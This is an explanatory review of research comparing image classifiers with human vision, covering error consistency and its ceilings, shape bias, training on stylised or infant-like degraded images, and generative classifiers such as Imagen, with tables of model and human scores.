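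Three scores compare a model with people. Accuracy difference is the squared gap between the model's accuracy and each person's, averaged over the tests. Observed consistency is the raw agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$, and error consistency is $\kappa$. Geirhos and colleagues also report average accuracy on the altered images. Some later papers instead summarise the benchmark with error consistency, shape bias and accuracy. Replacing accuracy difference with accuracy matters because a model that outperforms people is penalised under the first score but rewarded under the second.

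Of the 52 models tested in 2021, the best were more accurate than people on most of the sets, but their mistakes were less human. On the 12 sets where models had overtaken people, the more accurate models had no higher error consistency than the others. On the remaining five (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred photographs), people were still more accurate, and a model's accuracy predicted its error consistency almost perfectly. The cap on error consistency probably explains part of this difference, because it rises as a model's accuracy approaches people's from below and falls once the model overtakes them.

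The models' mistakes also depended more on their training data than on their architecture. On line drawings, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, two different convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, had an error consistency of 0.68 with each other, while ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on stylised images scored only 0.10. The difference was much smaller on silhouettes, where the corresponding figures were 0.71 and 0.67. CLIP, the vision-language model trained on 400 million images with text, made the most human-like mistakes of the 52 models. Noisy Student, a convolutional network trained on 300 million images, was much more accurate than people but had poor error consistency with them, so a large training set was not enough by itself.

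### The best possible result

No classifier can reach the maximum on every score. A classifier has to make mistakes to share people's mistakes, so perfect accuracy forces error consistency to zero. People also disagree with one another, so no single set of answers can match them all. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) worked out the best combinations of accuracy and error consistency that any classifier could reach in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*. These combinations form a curve called a Pareto frontier, along which one score can rise only if the other falls.

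The calculation needs no actual model, only the records of which images each person got right. Consider an imaginary observer with accuracy $p$, and let $q_j$ be the accuracy of person $j$ and $r_j$ the share of images that both get right. Error consistency can then be rewritten as

$$\kappa_j = \frac{2(r_j - p\,q_j)}{p + q_j - 2p\,q_j}$$

If the observer has to be right on a fixed number of images, then $p$ is fixed and only $r_j$ can change. Each image can therefore be given a weight that reflects how many people got it right, and the observer does best by being right on the images with the highest weights. Wolff and colleagues repeated this for every possible number of correct answers and combined the results across the benchmark. (OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro derived the formula from a description of the problem, and the researchers checked it.)

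The highest error consistency that any observer could reach with the people in the benchmark is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%. From there the frontier slopes down to zero as accuracy approaches 100%. Actual models are well inside it:

| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible for error consistency | 0.67 | | 67% |
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 72% |
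| Imagen (image generator used as a classifier) | 0.31 | 0.99 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 (vision-language model) | 0.28 | 0.60 | 78% |
| ViT-22B (vision transformer) | 0.26 | 0.87 | 80% |

Blurring the images before OpenCLIP classifies them raises its error consistency to 0.37.

The best possible score is far above the human one because 0.43 is the average error consistency between two people, and people make careless mistakes that nobody else shares. Suppose several people classify 100 images. All of them fail on the same ten difficult images, and each also misclassifies ten that everyone else gets right. Any two of them have an error consistency of 0.38, while a model that fails only on the ten difficult images scores 0.62 with each of them. A classifier that scored above 0.43 on the benchmark would therefore share people's common mistakes without adding many of its own, which would not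 make it more human than people.

Published human ceilings differ partly because both numbers can reasonably be called a ceiling, and partly because agreement between people depends on the test. The 0.43 is an average over 17 sets of images, excluding the conditions in which people did too badly. For silhouettes alone, *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) reports 0.49, with individual pairs of people ranging from 0.15 to 0.81. Brain-Score, a popular ranking of networks by their resemblance to the brain, uses the same human answers as the model-vs-human benchmark. But it adds a grey border to the images before models process them, and its error-consistency results do not match the benchmark's. It also divides each score by the human level.

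Viewing time also has a large effect. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people questions about pictures and measured how well each person's answers agreed with the majority of the others'. Agreement was 0.37 when people saw the picture for 80 milliseconds before seeing the question, and 0.63 when they knew the question in advance and could look for as long as they liked. Ceilings of 0.39 in one paper and 0.43 in another therefore need not contradict each other. A model's score means little unless it is compared with the human level for the same images, viewing conditions and method of averaging.

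### How precise the scores are

Researchers have usually published error consistency as a single number with no margin of error. Klein and colleagues estimated the margin by bootstrapping. They randomly drew a new set of the same size from the test images, allowing repeats, and recalculated the score. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores gives a confidence interval.

The intervals were wide. In a simulation of two observers with a true error consistency of 0.5, the interval spanned about 0.2 with 400 images, roughly the difference between people and machines that the 2021 study found. A single condition in the benchmark has between 160 and 640 images. The final scores are more stable because they average over many conditions, but when Klein and colleagues recalculated them for the 52 models, every model's interval still overlapped with its neighbours' in the ranking.

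The overall order was more stable than this suggests. Kendall's tau averaged 0.88 between the original ranking and the recalculated ones. Tau is the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so about 94% of pairs kept their order. On Brain-Score, CLIP was clearly first, but any of the other models in the top ten could have been second. (The Brain-Score intervals are estimates, since the site does not store models' individual answers.) Small differences, such as the 0.02 between OpenCLIP and ViT-22B in the table above, therefore deserve little weight.

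The main finding of the 2021 study still holds. People agree with one another more than they agree with models. Chance does not explain the difference, but unequal accuracy may explain some of it. In many of the benchmark's conditions, a model was so much more or less accurate than the people that its error consistency with them could not have been high, whichever images it got wrong. Two people usually have similar accuracies, so their error consistency can be higher.

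Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and an accuracy of around 75%, never above 90%. Observers who are nearly always right make so few mistakes that one or two images can change the result. Few studies meet this standard, because collecting a thousand trials per person is slow and expensive.

### Sorting the alterations by difficulty

The benchmark's averages also mix easy images with nearly impossible ones. A strength setting is no guide to difficulty, because the settings for blur, noise and contrast are on unrelated scales. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) replaced the settings with a common scale based on people's accuracy. If $a$ is a person's accuracy, they first convert it to $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, which spreads out values close to 100%. They then calculate

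$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_d - \bar{l}_u}{s_u}$$

where $\bar{l}_d$ and $\bar{l}_u$ are the average converted accuracies on altered and unaltered images, and $s_u$ is the standard deviation on unaltered images. People were right on about 89% of the unaltered images, so an alteration that reduced them to 50% would score about −7.6. On this scale, a blur at setting 5 is about as hard as a high-pass filter (which removes coarse structure and keeps fine detail) at setting 1, although the two kinds of picture look nothing alike.

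Xu and colleagues applied the scale to 14 of the 17 sets and used a clustering method to divide the conditions into four groups. In the easiest group, people did about as well as on unaltered images. In the hardest they were guessing, so the researchers left it out of the comparison with models, which is sensible because people who are guessing have no shared mistakes for a model to match. The two groups in between, of moderate and high difficulty, are the informative ones. People's confusions depended more on how hard the images were than on how they had been altered, which supports grouping the conditions by difficulty.

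For the comparison, the researchers used error consistency together with a stricter measure, misclassification agreement, which some of them had helped to introduce in 2025. It uses only the images that both observers got wrong, and it measures how often they gave the same wrong answer:

$$\text{misclassification agreement} = \frac{\tilde{p}_o - \tilde{p}_e}{1 - \tilde{p}_e}$$

Here $\tilde{p}_o$ is the share of these images on which the two wrong answers match, and $\tilde{p}_e$ is the share that would match by chance, given how often each observer uses each label. In the earlier example, the person and the model both got 50 images wrong. Suppose they gave the same wrong label on 20 of them, and chance would produce five matches. The score is then (0.4 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1), or 0.33.

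The two measures can differ. With very low contrast, people largely failed on the same images but gave different wrong answers, seemingly because a faint image gave them no particular idea of what it showed. Moderate noise and moderate blur produced similar error consistency between people, but noise produced much higher misclassification agreement. Noise apparently tends to make an object look like one specific other thing, so several people give the same wrong answer.

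Xu and colleagues tested 31 models and ranked them by the average of the two measures, relative to the agreement between people. Their paper contradicts itself on the result. The abstract has convolutional networks closer to people than vision transformers at moderate difficulty, and transformers closer at high difficulty. The introduction has it the other way round. The detailed results support the abstract:

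| Difficulty for people | Closer to people | Further from people |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Vision-language models, convolutional networks | Vision transformers |
| High | Vision-language models, vision transformers | Convolutional networks |

Both differences between the columns are statistically significant, but some alterations did not follow the overall pattern. Transformers were closer to people than convolutional networks were on blurred images even at moderate difficulty, and convolutional networks still did well on low-contrast images at high difficulty. No model's overall agreement with people came near the agreement between people, although several models approached it on misclassification agreement at moderate difficulty.

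Xu and colleagues take the reversal as evidence that the families use different visual features. Convolutional networks may, for example, depend on fine texture, which survives a mild alteration but not a severe one. Differences in accuracy could explain part of the reversal more simply. Vision transformers often remained very accurate at moderate difficulty, and a model that is much more accurate than people cannot have a high error consistency with them. At high difficulty, convolutional networks often failed on objects that people still recognised, which also limits error consistency. Accuracy cannot explain the whole reversal, because convolutional networks also had very low misclassification agreement on the hardest images, and that measure counts only images that both the model and the person got wrong.

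The family labels also need some caution. The researchers counted EfficientNet among the nine vision transformers, but it is a convolutional network, and it was trained on more images than the other convolutional networks. The vision-language models were also trained on far more data than most of the other models, so their advantage may come from the data as much as from the text. Only four people saw each condition, so the human level is uncertain too.

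### Where current models stand

The widest recent comparison is Athreya and Malladi's, from August 2026. They tested 45 models, including 23 commercial chat systems, on 80 of the silhouettes from the 2018 study, and compared them with the ten people who had classified the same images. The table gives a selection:

| Observer | Kind | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 72% | 0.49 |
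| Claude Opus 4.6 | chat system | 78% | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.5 | chat system | 76% | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | chat system | 82% | 0.48 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | vision-language model | 75% | 0.45 |
| DINOv2 | vision transformer | 80% | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | chat system | 79% | 0.39 |
| ConvNeXt-S | convolutional network | 80% | 0.37 |
| SigLIP | vision-language model | 84% | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | chat system | 83% | 0.32 |
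| ResNet-50 | convolutional network | 74% | 0.32 |
| ViT-B/16 | vision transformer | 76% | 0.22 |

Thirty-four of the 45 models were more accurate than the average person, but only four of them matched the error consistency between people. All four were chat systems: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5. Newer models were not reliably more human-like. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, had much lower error consistency with people than Opus 4.6, at almost the same accuracy. Scores also overlapped so much between families that a model's family is a poor guide to its score. Chat systems ranged from 0.29 to 0.59, and one of the two vision transformers in the table scored twice as high as the other.

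Eighty images is far below the thousand trials that Klein and colleagues recommend, so the order of the models is uncertain. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 includes the human level, and Athreya and Malladi treat its score as a tie with people. For the networks that cannot answer in words, the researchers used another 80 silhouettes to find the typical representation of each category, then assigned each test image to the nearest one. This help probably explains why ResNet-50 reached 74% here, whereas the convolutional networks in the 2020 study, which used their original ImageNet labels, averaged 54% on silhouettes.

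Silhouettes are also a favourable case, because they belong to the five sets on which models with large training collections had already narrowed the gap by 2021. The same chat systems might do worse on noise, low contrast and the other alterations. In Wolff and colleagues' comparison, the best scores without added filtering are still around 0.3 across the full benchmark, against 0.43 for people.

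Kang and colleagues' November 2026 experiment includes newer systems but tests a different skill. People and 20 vision-language models answered the same 960 two-choice questions about pictures. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash got 93.5% right, while people got 81.0% right even under the best viewing conditions. The highest error consistency between any model and people's majority answers was about 0.4, well below the 0.63 between one person and the rest.

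The most accurate chat systems tended to miss the same questions as people with unlimited time to look, and did so more than their accuracy and the difficulty of the questions would predict. CLIP-type models, which process the picture before they receive the question, were mostly more like people who had only glimpsed it, but their lower accuracy was enough to explain this. Kang and colleagues also asked 12 models to predict what a person would answer under a given condition, such as after an 80-millisecond glimpse. This changed between 9% and 60% of a model's answers but brought them no closer to people's. If chat systems follow the same pattern when they classify objects, the model-vs-human benchmark, which shows people each image for 200 milliseconds, may understate how closely the systems' mistakes resemble those of people with unlimited time.

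## Training on images that encourage the use of shape

A classifier learns to use whatever patterns in its training images accompany the labels, so researchers can change what it relies on by changing the images instead of the network. Processing the photographs so that texture no longer indicates the category encourages the classifier to use shape. Researchers first tried repainting or blurring the photographs. A more recent method starts with images degraded to match a newborn's eyesight and gradually restores them. Some of these methods raise shape bias nearly to the human level, but it is less certain that the resulting networks recognise whole shapes.

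### Stylised images

The best-known collection of this kind is Stylized-ImageNet, which Geirhos and colleagues made for the 2018 study that introduced the cue-conflict test. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from 79,434. One photograph of a lemur might have thick brushstrokes and the next one fine hatching. The outline mostly survives, but the surface texture now comes from a painting unrelated to the label.

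The algorithm behind the cue-conflict images adjusts each picture little by little, which would take too long for over a million photographs. Geirhos and colleagues therefore used a faster one called AdaIN, which also ensured that the training and test images came from different algorithms. AdaIN passes the photograph and the painting through a trained network. If $x$ stands for one filter's responses to the photograph and $y$ for its responses to the painting, AdaIN replaces $x$ with

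$$\sigma(y)\,\frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \mu(y)$$

where $\mu$ is the mean over all positions in the image and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. The filter still responds more strongly in some places than in others, which preserves the layout, but its average and spread now match the painting's. A second network turns the adjusted responses back into a picture.

To check that small patches were no longer enough to identify the label, the researchers trained BagNets, which process small areas of an image separately and add up the evidence from them. A BagNet using areas of nine by nine pixels had the right label among its five best guesses for 70% of ordinary photographs but only 10% of stylised ones. The score of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell much less, from 93% to 79%. But a BagNet using areas of 33 by 33 pixels, each about a fiftieth of the picture, still scored 49% on the stylised images.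 Stylising therefore leaves a good deal of local evidence, probably including the shapes of small parts such as eyes and wheels.

Geirhos and colleagues then compared four ways of training ResNet-50. The last column of the table gives scores on Pascal VOC, a standard test of object detection, which involves finding objects in a photograph and drawing boxes around them.

| Training images | Shape bias | Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet | Object detection |
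|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22% | 76.1% | 70.7 |
| Stylised | 81% | 60.2% | 70.6 |
| Both | at most 35% | 74.6% | 74.0 |
| Both, then ordinary only | at most 35% | 76.7% | 75.1 |

Training on stylised images alone nearly quadrupled shape bias but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 16 points. Some of that drop must have occurred because the network was not trained on ordinary photographs, so it does not measure exactly how much texture contributes to accuracy.

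The bottom row is the basis for the study's claim that increasing shape bias improves accuracy. This network, which Geirhos and colleagues named Shape-ResNet, beat the ordinary one by 0.6 points. But its shape bias was at most 35%, according to figures they published in 2020, so greater reliance on shape probably doesn't explain the gain. The network also trained on twice as many images. The pattern was the same in object detection. Both networks with mixed training improved, but the one with by far the highest shape bias did not.

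The evidence on robustness is better. The network trained only on stylised images was more accurate than the ordinary one on almost every kind of distorted image, including noisy and low-contrast ones, although it had not been trained on any of these distortions. Mixed training also improved accuracy on 13 of the 15 kinds of damage in ImageNet-C, a standard collection of corrupted photographs. It reduced the overall error score, on which AlexNet scores 100, from 76.7 to 69.3. The mixed network's low shape bias suggests that much of this gain may come from more varied training images.

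Stylised training also made the networks' mistakes somewhat more like people's. On cue-conflict images, error consistency with people was 0.07 for networks with a shape bias of about 21%, 0.10 for the network with a shape bias of 35%, and 0.20 for the one with a shape bias of 81%.

The network trained on stylised images did worse than the ordinary one on blurred images, the one exception to its gain in robustness. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain a lot of fine detail and that the network had come to depend on sharp edges.

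### Blurred images

Blurring the training images is a more direct way to discourage reliance on fine detail. The idea comes partly from research on infants, who see poorly at birth. Some vision scientists think this is an advantage, because a baby has to learn from coarse structure before detail is available. One piece of evidence is that children born with cataracts can have lasting difficulty with the arrangement of an object's parts, even after surgery. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) attribute this to a missed stage of development. But these children also saw very little in their first months, so missing a period of blurry vision in particular may not be the cause.

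Earlier experiments on networks mostly used one or a few fixed levels of blur, often with blurred images first and sharp ones later. According to Lu and colleagues, the networks became more robust but still had far less shape bias than people. In their own experiments, gradually reducing the blur during training raised shape bias only from 0.34 to 0.41. A likely reason is that texture still predicts the label and becomes available again once the images are sharp.

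Blurring probably has a modest effect on error consistency too. In networks trained on stylised images, a rise in shape bias from 21% to 35% went with a rise of only 0.03 in error consistency on cue-conflict images, and blurring changed shape bias by less than 14 percentage points. This estimate is rough, because blurring and stylising may change a network's mistakes in different ways.

Blurring also does not isolate shape very well, because it softens an object's outline along with its texture. In a test described in *Learning from infant perspective*, toddlers identified eight kinds of familiar object about as well from silhouettes as from realistic images, but less well from blurred ones. A training method meant to encourage the use of shape should therefore ideally remove surface detail and keep the outline.

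### The developmental visual diet

Lu and colleagues, in a paper revised in 2026, imitate more than the blur of an infant's eyesight. They gathered published measurements of visual acuity (the finest detail a person can make out), contrast sensitivity and colour vision from birth to age 25, and fitted a smooth curve to each. Each pass through the training images (an epoch) corresponds to an age, and the software degrades each image to the level the curves give for that age before the network receives it. They call this schedule a developmental visual diet (DVD). They always test the network on ordinary, sharp images.

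For acuity, the software applies a Gaussian blur. Its width in pixels works out as

$$\sigma = \frac{w}{750\,x}$$

where $w$ is the width of the image and $x$ is acuity as a Snellen fraction, the measure opticians use. An acuity of 20/600, roughly a newborn's, means seeing at 20 feet what an adult with normal sight sees at 600. For an image 224 pixels wide, this gives a blur of about nine pixels. In the earlier example of a tabby cat on a sofa, the broad pattern of cat and sofa would keep 88% of its contrast, while the stripes and hairs would disappear. At an adult's 20/20 the blur is 0.3 pixels, which is too little to notice.

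For contrast, the software splits the image into waves of light and dark and deletes the weak ones. At an age of $t$ months, it deletes every wave whose power is below

$$T_t = \frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1 - C_t)}{\max(\lfloor t/\lambda \rfloor,\,1)}$$

Here $P_{\max}$ is the power of the strongest wave in the image, and $C_t$ is contrast sensitivity at that age, on a scale from 0 to 1. When $C_t$ is close to 0 and $\beta$ is 0.0001, the threshold removes any wave with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest wave's power. Power in photographs falls steeply as detail gets finer, so even this low threshold removes much of the faint surface detail and leaves the strong waves that carry an object's overall structure. At full adult sensitivity the threshold is zero.

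Colour is simpler. The software mixes the colour image with a greyscale copy, starting from pure grey and ending with full colour.

Three settings control how much poor vision a network experiences:

- $\alpha$ is the number of months per epoch. All the networks trained for 300 epochs. At one month per epoch, the 25 years take up the whole of training, while at four months per epoch the network reaches adulthood after 75 epochs.
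- $\beta$ sets the contrast threshold at birth. A higher value deletes more of each image.
- $\lambda$ controls how quickly the threshold falls, in addition to the fall that comes from growing sensitivity. At 50, the extra reduction begins at 100 months. At 150, it does not begin until the very end.

Lu and colleagues tried 48 combinations of these settings on a small collection of 280,000 images and found that shape bias and accuracy tended to trade off. They picked one combination that favoured performance (DVD-P), one that favoured shape (DVD-S) and a balanced one (DVD-B). They then trained a ResNet-50 with each on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories:

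| Network | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | $\lambda$ | Shape bias | Top-1 accuracy on ecoset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, ordinary training | | | | 0.34 | 62.99% |
| DVD-P | 4 | 0.0004 | 50 | 0.70 | 65.03% |
| DVD-B | 2 | 0.0001 | 150 | 0.83 | about 58.7% |
| DVD-S | 1 | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.90 | plotted, no figure given |

DVD-P is the most interesting of these because it doubled shape bias and also gained two points of accuracy. DVD-B had a higher shape bias but lost 4.3 points of accuracy. Lu and colleagues show the accuracy of DVD-S only in a graph, but the trade-off they describe implies that it lost more.

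They chose the settings partly by their scores on the cue-conflict images, which could have inflated the results. But they did not readjust the settings for ecoset, and the scores there were close to those on the small collection (0.73, 0.82 and 0.94). The method also raised shape bias on ImageNet, in eight other networks including two vision transformers, and in networks trained without labels.

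The size of the improvement is less certain than it appears from the table. Each score comes from a single training run, so the two-point gain in accuracy could be partly luck. The shape biases are medians over the 16 categories instead of the usual share of all images. *Getting into Shape* (2025), a short conference paper by the same team, reports a shape bias of 45% for the ResNet-50 baseline, 11 points higher than in the table, but its figure for DVD-P, 71%, is nearly the same as the table's. Even against that higher baseline, the gain in shape bias is far larger than the one from blur alone.

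Lu and colleagues also tested DVD-B on 16 kinds of damaged image. At the strongest settings, it was about twice as accurate as the baseline on noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate on faults such as JPEG compression and missing pixels. The training schedule included neither noise nor weather, so the benefit extends beyond the kinds of damage used in training. DVD-B's accuracy on blurred objects and faces also declined roughly as people's did.

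Under one standard attack, accuracy on adversarial images, which are altered to mislead the network, rose from 11% to 39%. But the attack was weak. It could change each pixel by at most a thousandth of the full brightness range, about a quarter of one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and researchers commonly test attacks more than ten times as strong.

### Which parts of the schedule matter

A network on this schedule receives much more varied images than an ordinary one, and this variety alone might have raised shape bias. To test this, Lu and colleagues trained a version of DVD-B with the same levels of degradation in random order. Over three training runs, the network trained in chronological order labelled more cue-conflict images by shape and fewer by texture than the shuffled one. The gap was clearest in the middle and later parts of training. One might have expected the opposite,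 because by then the chronological network was receiving increasingly clear images while the shuffled one was still receiving some heavily degraded ones.

The timing also suggests that early experience has a lasting effect. After ten epochs, a simulated age of about 20 months, DVD-B already had a strong shape bias, which it largely kept as the detail returned. Lu and colleagues compare this with children, who use shape to name objects by about age two. The match in age means little because it depends on how many months the researchers assign to each epoch.

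They also let the three abilities develop separately and in every combination. Shape bias was 0.41 with acuity alone, 0.44 with acuity and colour, 0.73 with contrast sensitivity alone, and 0.85 with all three. Lu and colleagues write at one point that contrast sensitivity alone matched the full schedule, but its shape bias was somewhat lower. Contrast sensitivity was also the most important of the three for robustness. Acuity and colour helped with some kinds of blur and with JPEG compression, but hardly at all with noise or weather.

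This result is surprising because earlier work had concentrated on blur. Lu and colleagues explain it by the difference between coarse and strong structure. Blurring keeps all coarse patterns, including faint ones that are little more than uneven shading, while the contrast threshold keeps the strong patterns, which tend to come from the object's overall form.

The comparison is not quite even, however. Contrast sensitivity matures more slowly than acuity, so the network spends more epochs on low-contrast images than on blurred ones. Lu and colleagues could also tune the strength of the contrast threshold through $\beta$ and $\lambda$, whereas measurements of children's acuity fix the amount of blur at each age. A longer or heavier blur might have done better. The controls show which part of this training method works, but they are weak evidence about which part of infant vision gives people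 their shape bias. The researchers caution that the schedule only approximates what infants see, though they got similar results with several more realistic versions of the contrast step, including one in which sensitivity varied with the fineness of the pattern.

### The claim to the highest shape bias

Wolff and colleagues list a shape bias of 0.99 for the image generator Imagen, compared with 0.90 for Lu and colleagues' DVD-S on ecoset and 0.94 on the smaller collection. On this measure, which is the usual one, Lu and colleagues are wrong to describe their result as "the strongest reported reliance on shape information to date". They did not compare their networks with Imagen.

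*Getting into Shape* makes a narrower claim, that the method surpasses conventional vision models trained on natural images. That may be true, but the margin is small. The vision transformer ViT-22B has a shape bias of 0.87, and its score and DVD-S's are averaged differently. It is more impressive that DVD-S reached its score with a ResNet-50 trained on only 1.5 million images. That network has about 25 million weights, while ViT-22B has 22 billion.

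### Whole shapes or less texture

A network's shape bias can rise because it names the shape more often or the texture less often. During training, DVD-B came to label a larger share of all cue-conflict images by shape and a smaller share by texture.

Part of the increase in shape bias may still come from ignoring the background, which style transfer covers with the misleading texture. A network that had only learned to do this would classify images by shape more often, even if it was no better at recognising shapes. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) found that shape bias rose in every network tested as the background texture became less noticeable. Lu and colleagues mapped which areas of the cue-conflict images most influenced each network's classifications, and found that the baseline relied on small patches or on the background, while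 DVD-B relied on areas spread across the object.

For a harder test, Lu and colleagues used IllusionBench, a set of 6,874 images in which elements of a scene form a hidden shape. For example, the rooftops of a medieval village might form a cat. The set includes 16 shapes and 11 kinds of scene. Shape recall is the share of images on which the classifier names the shape, and scene recall is the share on which it names the scene.

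| Classifier | Kind | Shape recall |
|---|---|---|
| DVD-S | convolutional network | 36.21% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | chat system | 21.24% |
| ViT-L | vision transformer | 17.13% |
| DVD-P | convolutional network | 16.43% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | vision-language model | 15.45% |
| GPT-4o | chat system | 15.17% |
| ResNet-50, stylised training | convolutional network | 14.32% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | convolutional network | 8.71% |

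In the table, DVD-S and the network with stylised training have similar scores on cue-conflict images, but DVD-S named the hidden shape two and a half times as often. Lu and colleagues also plotted the networks' representations of the images. The DVD networks' representations fell into groups by hidden shape, while the stylised network's fell into groups by scene, as the ordinary network's did. Stylised training evidently teaches a network to disregard texture but does little to help it find a shape spread across the whole picture. This agrees with the visual-anagram results of Doshi and colleagues.

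DVD-S is still far from reliable. It named the scene on another 20% of the images, and neither the shape nor the scene on 44%. Most other classifiers named the scene on about 60%, so much of DVD-S's advantage comes from giving fewer scene answers, as well as from finding more shapes.

The comparison with chat systems is the weakest part of the test. Lu and colleagues write that they explicitly prompted these systems to look for the shape, but in the prompt they published, they ask only for the best match among ImageNet's 1,000 class names. Someone given that prompt and a picture of a cat-shaped village might reasonably answer "castle". *UniG2U-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that reuses tasks from IllusionBench, tells the model that the background contains an icon and offers a short list of possible answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o are also old, so their low scores are poor evidence of what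 current systems can see.

Even DVD-S may have succeeded without learning how an object's parts fit together. The hidden shapes consist largely of broad areas of light and dark, which people can often bring out by squinting, so a network that had learned to give more weight to strong, coarse patterns would find them more easily. Visual anagrams, which differ only in how their patches are arranged, could help to show whether DVD-S uses the arrangement of parts, but Lu and colleagues did not test it on them.

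## Generative classifiers and the effect of blurring

Imagen, a Google model that generates images from written descriptions, has the highest shape bias on record, although it was not trained to classify images. When researchers used it as a classifier in 2023, its mistakes were also more like people's than those of any earlier model. This seemed to support an old theory that the brain recognises objects with the help of an internal model of how they look. In 2026 Wolff and colleagues proposed the more mundane explanation that Imagen receives smaller, blurrier pictures than other classifiers. A controlled experiment published three months later suggests that learning to model images does make a network somewhat more like people, but the experiment has problems of its own.

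### How an image generator can classify

Most image classifiers are discriminative, meaning they learn the probability of each label given the image, $p(y \mid x)$. This requires only features that separate the classes. If a network can already tell cows from camels by the colour of the ground, learning about humps would barely reduce its training loss.

A generative classifier learns the reverse, $p(x \mid y)$, which is how probable the image is given the label. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

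$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(x \mid y')\,p(y')}$$

If all labels are equally likely beforehand, the classifier chooses the label that makes the image most probable. To give photographs of cows a high probability, the classifier has to represent everything in them, the legs and horns as well as the field.

This may make a classifier less likely to rely on shortcuts. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained ordinary and generative classifiers from scratch on the same images and tested them where the usual shortcut fails. One task was to decide whether a person in a photograph has blond hair. Few of the blond people in the training photographs are men, so a network can do well by using gender as a clue. In the group where each did worst, an ordinary classifier was right 50.5% of the time and a generative one 69.4%. On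 birds in front of misleading backgrounds, the figures were 32.2% and 79.4%. Balancing the classes in the training data did almost as well on the hair task (68.9%) but didn't help with the birds. The two kinds of classifier had different architectures, and Li and colleagues did not compare either with people.

Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, made that comparison. They took three existing generators and ran them on the model-vs-human benchmark. Two of them, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from a picture with the help of a text description. To classify a picture of a dog with the texture of clocks, the researchers added random noise to it and had the generator reconstruct it once per category, with prompts such as "A bad photo of a dog" and "A bad photo of a clock". The right description should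 help the generator most, so they chose the category whose reconstruction was closest to the original picture. In symbols, the answer is the label $y$ with the smallest value of

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,w_t\,\lVert x - \tilde{x}(x_t, y, t)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $x_t$ is the same picture with noise level $t$ between 0 and 1, and $\tilde{x}$ is the reconstruction. The average is over many noise samples, and the weight $w_t = e^{-7t}$ makes lightly noised versions count most. A small average error indicates a high $p(x \mid y)$, so this approximates Bayes' rule with equally likely labels.

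Imagen performs these steps on pixels and Stable Diffusion on a compressed version of the image. The third generator, Parti, builds an image piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence, and computes the probability directly. None of the three is a practical classifier. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a diffusion model would need 1,000 reconstructions for every sample of noise.

### Imagen's scores and their possible causes

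Jaini and colleagues compared the generators with dozens of other models, including CLIP, which they tested both with the generators' single prompt and with its usual set of 80:

| Classifier | Width of input | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 64 pixels | 0.31 | 99% | 71% |
| Stable Diffusion | 512 pixels | 0.26 | 93% | 69% |
| Parti | 256 pixels | 0.23 | 92% | 58% |
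| CLIP, 80 prompts | 224 pixels | 0.28 | 57% | 71% |
| CLIP, one prompt | 224 pixels | 0.26 | 80% | 55% |

All three generators had a shape bias of 92% to 99%, which is within the range of individual people and which no earlier model had reached. They did much worse than people on rotated images, and they also struggle to draw an upside-down dog. Jaini and colleagues also tested the diffusion models on the well-known drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. When prompted with either animal, the models reconstructed it where people see it.

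These results mattered to vision scientists because of a debate that goes back to Hermann von Helmholtz, who suggested in 1867 that the brain infers the likely causes of what reaches the eye. That would require some model of how objects produce images, so if a generative classifier made the most human-like mistakes, it was a hint that he was right. Jaini and colleagues called generative classifiers "one of the leading behavioral models of human object recognition".

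They were more careful about the cause than later accounts of their work suggest. They noticed that the diffusion models' reconstructions usually lacked texture, and they suspected that training a model to remove noise makes it rely on coarse structure. Across 60 models, accuracy on blurred images had a correlation of 0.59 with shape bias. They then trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on photographs with diffusion-style noise. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%, and to 78% when the test images were noisy too.

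However, its mistakes hardly became more like people's. Error consistency was 0.21 with ordinary training, 0.24 with noise in training only, and 0.18 with noise in both training and testing, where accuracy fell to 43%. So noise can explain much of the generators' shape bias, but not Imagen's error consistency of 0.31.

The table also supports generative classifiers as a group less strongly than the headline result does. Only Imagen had higher error consistency than CLIP. CLIP's shape bias was 23 points higher with one prompt than with 80, so comparing the generators' single-prompt scores with CLIP's usual 80-prompt score exaggerates the difference. Jaini and colleagues acknowledge that the models also differed in size, training data and language component.

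### Blurring the input of an ordinary classifier

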